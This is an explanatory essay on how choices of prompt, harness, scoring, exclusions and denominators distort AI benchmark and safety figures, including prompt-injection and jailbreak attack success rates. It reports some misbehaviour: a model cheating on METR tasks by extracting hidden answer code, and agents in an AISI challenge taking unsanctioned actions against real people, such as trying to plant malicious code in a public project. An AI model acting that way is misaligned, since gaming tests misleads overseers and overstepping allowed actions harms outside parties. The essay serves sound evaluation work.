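According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 reject Martínez's conclusion. Even if the score of 298 is right, the choice of comparison group is still an issue. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, Martínez said that the fairest comparison was with first-time candidates or, if the claim is about lawyers, with those who pass. His case against the February group is convincing, because few readers would guess that "test takers" meant mostly people who had failed before. GPT-4 still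 passed comfortably by the usual standard, and OpenAI could have reported that without a percentile.

### Fifty-seven people and eight attempts

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview documents its comparison with people much better. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, supplied unpublished measurements of how well RNA sequences perform an unstated function. Participants predicted how well other sequences would perform and designed new ones. The prediction score measures how closely the predicted ranking matches the true one, and the design score counts only the best sequence proposed. Anthropic treats the test as an early indicator of whether a model could design novel biological sequences, an ability that people could misuse.

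Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's mean score over eight attempts with the scores of 57 people. It set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. The model passed the 75th percentile on both prediction and design, and its prediction score was also above the 90th percentile. It did not pass the best human score on either task.

The card describes the participants as coming from the leading edge of the American labour market in machine learning for biology since 2018. It also calls them "candidates", which suggests that Dyno used the task for hiring. The description of the test doesn't explain how Dyno chose them, when each took the test or what software they had. Someone who took it in 2018 would have had much weaker tools than someone who took it in 2025. The time limits were similar. Participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours,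 and the model could use its tools for two hours.

With 57 people, the 75th percentile is roughly the 15th-best score. If the participants were a random sample from a larger group, a 95% interval for that group's 75th percentile would run from about the 21st-best score to the 8th-best. Mythos Preview's prediction result is robust to this uncertainty, because the 90th percentile is above the top of this range. Its design result is less certain, because the card says only that the model passed the 75th percentile. The model's mean is also uncertain, because it comes from only eight attempts.

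Comparing a model's mean with what appear to be single human tries is probably fair to the people. Some of the variation in human scores is luck, so people's own averages would lie closer together than their single scores. If luck accounted for half the variance, a model whose mean equalled the 75th percentile of single tries would beat about 83% of people's averages. The second threshold, the best of 57 scores, is even stricter because luck probably raised that score.

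Two other choices could favour the model. Counting only the best design helps whoever submits more designs, and the card doesn't give the numbers submitted. Anthropic also ran its automated biology tests on several versions of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score for each test, to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. That is sensible when looking for danger, but the model's reported mean may therefore be the highest of several versions' means.

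In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added the median score of all the designs and a separate prediction score for the top 5% of sequences, because it had found that these showed the differences between recent models better. Choosing measures after seeing the results can introduce selection, but Anthropic kept both human thresholds on the original scores, so the new measures couldn't affect whether a model passed. The median did add information, since Mythos 5 was about equal to Mythos Preview on its best designs but had a lower median.

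The July card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 used the same thresholds. All three later cards report that the model's mean passed the 75th percentile, but none reports that the mean beat the best person. Each also mentions a single attempt that did beat the best person. Mythos 5 did so on the best design, Opus 5 on prediction for the top sequences, and Mythos 5.1 on both kinds of prediction.

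These single attempts are much weaker evidence than the means. If a model's eight attempts and the 57 human scores all came from the same distribution, there would be about a 12% chance (8/65) that one of the model's attempts was the best of the 65. For a model that averaged exactly the 75th percentile and varied as much as people do, the chance would be about one in three on each measure. Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 "matches the top US labor-market performers" is reasonable if it refers to the top quarter of these participants, but the means don't show that the model equals the best of them.

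The charts in the cards also leave out individual attempts that scored below the human median. The April card says this removed one attempt by an older model and none by Mythos Preview. The June and July cards apply the same rule but don't give a count, so readers can't tell from the plotted attempts alone how often a model scored below the human median.

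## Choosing the prompt, the software, the scoring rule and the exclusions

Anyone who runs an evaluation has to choose the wording of the prompt, the software around the model, what counts as success, which results to leave out and which benchmarks to report. If they make these choices after seeing scores, each one is another chance to select a favourable result. Suppose there are five choices, each with two defensible options whose scores differ by 2 points, and the effects add up. Someone who always ends up with the higher-scoring option will report a figure 5 points above the average of the 32 possible combinations.

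### Forty prompts for one task

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search tools use these lists to find relevant documents. Many recent embedding models take a short instruction, such as "Retrieve semantically similar text". The standard benchmarking software, mteb, scores each of these models with a single instruction per task, which the model's developer can supply.

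Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much scores depend on the prompt. They tested six small models on 11 data sets. For every task, they had three language models write 15 instructions each, then removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45 per task. They ran each model with every remaining instruction and looked at where the model's published score fell among the results.

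For a typical task, the standard deviation across instructions was 2% to 6% of the average score, but for some models and tasks it reached 30% to 45%. When classifying Amazon reviews, the model KaLM scored 0.958 with its best instruction and 0.808 with its worst, "Assign a category to this text:".

Some published scores were unusually low. The BGE family of models did badly on several classification and similarity tasks, probably because its default instruction is written for search ("Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:"). But most models' published scores tended to be above the median of their results. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may publish the score from whichever instruction worked best during development.

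However, a score above the median doesn't prove that anyone selected it. If the developer trained the model on its default instruction, users who follow the documentation will get the published score. The median is a better guide for users who write their own instructions.

According to the study, any of the six models can reach or approach first place if it gets its best instruction and every rival gets its worst. A developer could arrange this in its own write-up but not on a public leaderboard. When only one model switches to its best instruction, the gain is much smaller. In the main text, the largest BGE model rises from fifth place to third, but in the appendix, which averages over 1,000 resamplings, it ranks about fourth before and after. The biggest gain in the appendix is the smallest BGE model's, from an average rank of 5.6 to 4.2.

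Prompts may also matter less for larger models on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested different prompts and sampling settings with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant. A developer who published the 80% would still benefit from picking the highest score.

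The same effect would raise even the score of a model that knows nothing. Random guessing on 198 questions with four options averages 25%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 198) = 3.1 points

If a model guesses independently on each prompt, the best-of-N formula gives an expected highest score of about 28.6% over five prompts and nearly 32% over forty. The expected mean over prompts stays at 25%. A developer who reports the maximum should therefore compare it with the maximum expected from guessing, not with 25%.

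### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that prompts a model, gives it tools, manages its memory and collects its answers. The harness made an unusually large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives these scores for Astra on games that are not public:

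| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, a model retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also uses OpenAI-designed features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. The best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings, but this hardly affects the comparison, since the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

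ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the Provider Adapter harness to test how well a model performs with its own provider's features. ARC Prize reports both scores with labels, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

OpenAI was less careful in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and has a table that puts this beside 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote says that Astra used OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, but it doesn't say that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without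 mentioning the different harnesses. With both models on the Standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI had already made the case for its settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by Sol's low score and examined the model's attempts. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get.

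This is a good argument, because few people would use a model that forgets its plan after every move. But OpenAI looked for a fault because the score was disappointing, which risks a one-sided correction like that of the analyst in the first section, who opened only the logs of low-scoring runs.

TNW's title gives the harness too much credit. With the same two settings, Sol reached 38.3% and Astra almost 100%, so the model clearly matters, although the two scores come from different sets of games. It is less clear how far Astra leads other companies' models when they also have tailored software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% without the company's harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is correct, Astra's lead over Opus 5 disappears once both have suitable software.

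Harnesses also matter in programming tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and automated tests check the model's solutions. Epoch AI found that switching the harness, which it calls a scaffold, changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The best models have since left little room for improvement on this benchmark, with Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listing a top score of 97% in September 2026.

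### What counts as success

Changing the scoring rule can change a score as much as changing the harness. OpenAI's announcement reports in its text that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A table further down labels the figure a "partial score" on a subset of tasks that work offline, but someone who reads only the text could easily think that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks.

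If *f* is the share of tasks a model finishes and *g* is its average credit on the others, then

partial score = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *g*

Under partial-credit scoring, a model that finishes 20% of the tasks and earns about 66% credit on the rest scores 72.6%. A model that finishes 72.6% of the tasks and earns nothing on the others gets the same score. A full-completion score of 20% for one model and a partial-credit score of 73% for another could therefore describe equally good models.

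Partial credit is useful to researchers because it shows progress before a model can finish any task. A customer who needs a form submitted will care more about full completion. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also use different tasks and grading. In another footnote, OpenAI says the Claude scores in its table use the official settings, not the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

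Automated tests can also pass work that its intended users would reject. In an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their code and said whether they would accept them. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores.

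That gap also depends on a scoring choice. The maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment made the gap smaller, but it is reasonable because nobody should expect a model to satisfy reviewers who reject a third of good human work.

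Different scoring rules can even reverse a ranking. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, trained six small Norwegian language models on different collections of text and compared them in two ways. Both methods took the maximum over several prompts, but they differed in five other respects. One method had the model rate the full text of each answer and counted how often it preferred the right one. The other had it choose among lettered options and measured the probability it gave to the right letter. (The weights in the average differed too.)

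The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two results was −0.6, so the methods agreed on the order of only 3 of the 15 pairs of models. The model that came first by one method came last by the other. A team choosing training data could have drawn opposite conclusions depending on the method, though this one example doesn't show how far rankings usually move. The models were also small and early in their training, and Qian and colleagues found that the best method changes as models grow.

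### Which results to leave out

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the treatment of a few awkward results. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

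| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four attempts in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon can vary even more. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the success rate greatly changes the task length at which that rate crosses 50%.

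All three treatments can bias the result. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success rewards the model for finding flaws in the test. Excluding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded on them about as often as it did on its honest attempts. In Sol's case, excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

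METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure, so it left METR the least room to choose, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate. A company would prefer the 270-hour figure if it wanted to impress customers and the 11.3-hour figure if it wanted to reassure regulators. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

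Leaving items out for technical reasons is usually less serious. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its infrastructure. It also disclosed that the score would be 52.1% if all 23 counted as failures. If the model had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7%, which is 4.6 points higher.

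OpenAI also used 477 problems for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 489 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later Claude models. Epoch leaves out 16 problems and estimates that this would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The effect could reach 3.2 points only if a model solved every other problem and none of those 16.

Omissions like these probably have little effect on scores because the usual causes, such as tests that need internet access, are unrelated to how well a model answers. The risk of bias is greater if the evaluator decides separately for each model which failures to blame on the infrastructure. Even a harmless omission makes it harder to interpret a one-point lead over a model tested on all 500 problems.

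### Which benchmarks to report

A developer can also leave out whole benchmarks. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how much this could improve the apparent performance of methods for predicting series such as monthly tourist numbers. They ran 13 methods on 13 data sets, then looked for the selection of data sets that would make each method look best.

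With four data sets, reportedly typical of published studies, 6 of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and 10 (77%) could finish in the top three. With three data sets, the numbers rose to 7 and 12. Using six data sets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but 10 methods could still reach the top three. One method, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual data sets but could come first on a selection of six.

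Roque and colleagues assume that the researcher has seen the results for all 715 ways of choosing four data sets from 13 and picks the most flattering. Their percentages therefore show what researchers could achieve by selecting data sets, not how often they do it. A flattering result might be even easier to get in a real study, because researchers also choose which rival methods to include, and it is easier to come first among five methods than among 13.

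Reporting results on only selected data sets can make even a useless method look good. To show this, *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) invents a method for classifying time series that throws away the first quarter of each series and otherwise does nothing new. The method clearly beats the usual one on 20 chosen data sets, but results from the whole archive confirm it is a bad idea. The paper also quotes a study that used 48 of the archive's 85 data sets. The researchers may have chosen those 48 fairly before running anything, but outsiders cannot tell.

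### When tuning is fair

Developers reply that they need freedom to tune. A model may do badly with a harness that wasn't designed for it, and customers can learn little from the resulting score about the product they would use. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen accept part of this argument. They found that trying even a few instructions takes almost no resources and can improve results by up to 10 points, and anyone using the model can do the same.

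Running every model under the same conditions can still favour some models over others. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, uses one uniform set-up for every model. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading commercial products to measure what AI can do at its best. It also warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test.

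Tuning is fair if every system in the comparison gets the same opportunity, and if the developer tunes and reports on separate data and discloses what it did. The same opportunity can mean using one set-up for all systems or putting similar effort into finding the best set-up for each. Epoch took the first approach when it overhauled its SWE-bench harness in February 2026. It retested key models and stopped showing the older scores in its default chart. Using separate data removes the selection effect, as retesting a winning variant does. An evaluator can also choose a method by criteria that don't depend on which model wins. Qian and colleagues prefer methods whose scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models in a stable order.

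Astra's 99.9% meets two of these conditions. OpenAI had chosen its two settings by July, using an older model and the public games, and ARC Prize then scored Astra on different games. OpenAI also disclosed the harness, though only in a footnote. But the comparison with Sol was unequal, because Sol scored 7.8% without those settings. OpenAI could have compared that score with Astra's 62.7% instead and still reported a lead of 55 points.

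## Safety figures, where a low number is the good result

On most safety tests, a developer benefits from a low score, so selective reporting pulls the published figure down instead of up. Suppose ten variants of a model all give harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests, and the developer tests each on its own sample of 400. The standard error of each measured rate is about 1.1 points, so by the best-of-N formula the lowest of the ten should be about 3.3%. If the developer releases that variant and reports its score, the published failure rate is about a third lower than the true one.

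Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. The developer still benefits from a low score, but a cautious reader should look at the model's best run. The eight runs in the first section averaged 60 and peaked at 77. If they tested office work, 77 would overstate how useful the model is to someone who runs it once. If they tested skill at breaking into computer networks, 77 would fairly represent the danger and 60 would understate it, because an attacker can also run the model eight times.

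| Claim | Flattering figure | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| The model is useful | Best run | Average run |
| The model rarely fails | Average over many easy tests | Rate in the worst category, or over many attempts |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Average run, or the best of a few | Best of many runs, with good tools and no safeguards |

Even the best run can be falsely reassuring if the model had only a few attempts. Claude Mythos Preview finished the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a set of three attempts would all fail about a third of the time, and the institute would then have found no sign that the model could finish. A developer that stops testing early can therefore get a lower danger score even if it reports every run.

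### One attempt and a hundred attempts

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the relevant figure is pass@k. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. A developer could truthfully say that the model resists 99% of attacks, even though a critic would be right that a persistent attacker will probably get through.

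Real attempts are seldom independent, so testers need to measure the risk from repeated attempts directly. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

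The results would be almost the same if attacks never worked in 37% of the scenarios and worked 7.5% of the time in the rest, which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures would fit too, but the shortfall probably occurs because some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

Single-attempt rates can also hide differences between models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports Gray Swan's results on another test, which used attacks that had already worked on several models. The attack success rate for one attempt was 0.1% for Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. With 100 attempts, it was 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's rate was therefore twice that of Mythos 5 over 100 attempts, but their single-attempt rates looked equal because they were rounded to one decimal place.

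### Averages over uneven categories

If 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the pooled attack success rate is 4%. Suppose 38 of those successes came from one category with 100 attempts. That category's rate is 38%, while the rate across the other categories is 2 in 900, or about 0.2%, so the pooled rate is a poor estimate of either. A developer could also add 1,000 attempts that the model always resists, which would halve the pooled rate to 2% without making the model any safer.

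Claude Opus 4.6's results were similarly uneven. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the model in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking enabled, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Averaging the two settings would understate the risk to anyone who lets the model use a desktop computer and overstate it for programmers.

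### Successful attempts or broken scenarios

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic gives both for Mythos 5, in tests where an attacker could refine its attacks:

| Setting | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | None | 0.45% | 8 of 40 (20%) |
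| | Standard | 0.41% | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | None | 0.82% | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| | Standard | 0.46% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | None | 29.7% | 71 of 129 (55%) |
| | Standard | 6.5% | 25 of 129 (19%) |
| | Updated | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, a slightly smaller share of attempts succeeded with the safeguards, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose. A developer could publish only the first figure to claim an improvement, or a critic could quote only the second to claim a deterioration, but neither claim would be well supported. Anthropic explains that the increase came from scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and that it wasn't statistically significant (P ≈ 0.45).

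The 36 successes without safeguards (0.45% of 8,000 attempts) were also concentrated in 8 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, we would expect about 24 scenarios to have at least one success.

A percentage can look more precise than it is when a test has few scenarios. Anthropic's computer-use test has 14, so one scenario moves the result by about 7 points. Opus 4.6's figures of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests they came from a test of the same size.

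The browser test uses another denominator, because Anthropic counts only the attacks that the model viewed. This is a sensible way to measure how well a model resists attacks it encounters, but it doesn't give the share of browsing sessions that an attacker would take over. The results also depend heavily on safeguards. Without them, Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8 with thinking enabled (attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, against 31.5%), but with the standard safeguards it did much worse (6.5% against 0.5%). Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response. The 0% result with those safeguards comes from the same test, so it is less convincing than a result on new scenarios would be.

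OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives its main internal result for prompt injection as the average share of queries on which the model resists the attack. This share rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The same change can be reported as a 3.6-point rise in resistance or a 94% fall in failures, and the second sounds much larger.

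TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same 3.77% for Sol as an attack success rate. It cautions that OpenAI's percentages are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. Comparing Astra's 0.21% with Mythos 5's 0.1% on Gray Swan's test doesn't show which model is safer, because the attacks and scenarios were different.

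OpenAI counted successful scenarios rather than successful attempts when it presented GPT-Red, its automated attacker. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. Counting scenarios makes sense here because an attacker needs to succeed only once. But it also tends to give a higher figure than counting attempts, and a high figure is the good result for an attacking tool.

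Companies also differ in how much they publish. A VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 gave results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 gave one score on known attacks. Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Safety figures are more informative when models are tested under the same conditions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for several companies' models on one benchmark. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against Sol. With a single attempt, they succeeded 3.1% of the time against Sol, which is still more often than with 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic has an interest in publishing this comparison, but both models faced the same benchmark with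 the same number of attempts.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately.

The first condition fails when one rate is measured over many more attempts than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of researchers who reported an 89% success rate for their own attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack could draw on 392 responses to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising. The established attack got one response. If each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent responses would include at least one harmful one 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better,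 but comparing these two rates doesn't show that it is.

Chouldechova's group also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and collected 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as harmful. An earlier study had tested 17 attack methods on the same model, and the best had a success rate of 88%. The two studies used different judges, so their rates aren't exactly comparable, but much of the apparent success of such attacks could come from the number of tries.

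The requests in a safety test may be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities, which were supposed to break OpenAI's usage policy, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It counted answers to harmless questions as safety failures, which made those models look less safe than they were. A test full of requests that any model would refuse makes models look safer than they are.

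The judge, usually another AI model, can also distort the comparison. If α is the true attack success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against two models, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. If it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures are 76% and 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks 14 points safer, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes.

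False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures will produce a measured rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A judge that has no false alarms but misses half the real successes would produce a rate of 0.05%. Published rates below 1% are therefore unreliable unless the developer has checked its judge carefully. Anthropic's browser test avoids some of this problem by using a program to verify whether an injection succeeded.

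*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging harm on identical model outputs. The choice of method and cutoff changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model seemed more robust. The experiment covered only two open models, two attacks and one set of English requests, so it doesn't establish how often rankings reverse.

Building a test from older models' failures also makes comparisons unfair. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a new test made of the 100 prompts that defeated the older model, that model would fail 100% of the time and the newer one about 10%. OpenAI's fixed set of adversarial prompts has a milder version of this problem, because attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models are therefore expected to score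 lower. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the attacker in Anthropic's coding test had trained against that model.

### What no failures can establish

If a model has no failures in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If a system has no failures in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A clean record over 100 runs is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

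The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. No attack succeeded against Mythos 5 with the updated safeguards either, and it faced ten attempts per scenario. Treating those roughly 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the limit to 0.23%, but ten attempts at the same scenario provide much less information than ten different scenarios. Both limits also assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and a determined attacker has good reason to try something different.

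Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change a reader's estimate of a model's failure rate. If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, has a 59% chance of finding no failures. If the model fails half as often, the chance is 77%, so a clean result favours the lower rate only slightly. Common failures are much easier to rule out, since 299 clean prompts are enough to put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1%.

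Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and possible failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate. But as Kaur notes elsewhere, a single failure also points towards the lower rate, because the expected numbers of failures are 5.2 and 2.6.

The quality of the attacks matters as well as their number. For a given success rate against unsafe models, a failed attack is better evidence of safety when the method rarely succeeds against safe ones. Suppose a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the method instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, the odds would fall only to two thirds of what they were.

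### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The choice of denominator makes a large difference in the *Incident Report* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026. The institute had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

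The institute published the run counts for the two models involved. The counts for the other five together, and the number of affected Mythos 5 runs, follow by subtraction:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 6 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 | 16 |

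A headline could give the rate as 8%, 16 per 100 or 21%. The 8% is the share of runs affected, pooled across models, and it describes no individual model well. The 16 counts actions per 100 runs (19 actions in 122 runs). It is the easiest figure to misread, because a reader who takes it as the percentage of runs affected will get nearly double the true share.

If the runs were independent, a difference at least this large between Mythos 5 and Sol would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But AISI says that the actions mostly came from one sustained line of activity, and that an agent left instructions that later agents found and used, so nine affected runs are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. If those runs weren't evenly divided between the models, the prompt could explain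 part of the difference.

The clean record of the other five models isn't very reassuring either. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have no incidents in nine runs about 7.5% of the time.

None of these percentages estimates how often the publicly available models would behave this way. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The report does establish that both models could take such actions under those conditions, because one run of each is enough to show that.

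### Scoring the worst of several answers

For some uses, one bad answer matters more than several good ones. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests models on health conversations and marks their answers against criteria that doctors wrote. OpenAI reported worst-of-k scores as well as average scores. For a worst-of-k score, the model answers each question *k* times, and the score is the average of the lowest mark on each question.

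Suppose one health assistant always scores 70, while another scores 90 three quarters of the time and 20 otherwise. The second has the higher average, at 72.5. With four answers to each question, it avoids a bad one only 32% of the time, so its worst-of-4 score is

0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 20 = 42

The first assistant still scores 70. A patient who will follow whatever advice comes back has good reason to prefer it.

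Worst-of-*k* scores have a selection effect of their own, because the lowest mark may reflect a grading error. If every answer deserves 70 and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the worst of 16 marks will average about 61. The score also falls as *k* rises, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same *k* and equally reliable graders.

OpenAI uses the same principle to measure Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules. In tests where attackers adapt over a conversation and get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n*, which is the safety equivalent of pass^k.

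### What averages and worst cases support

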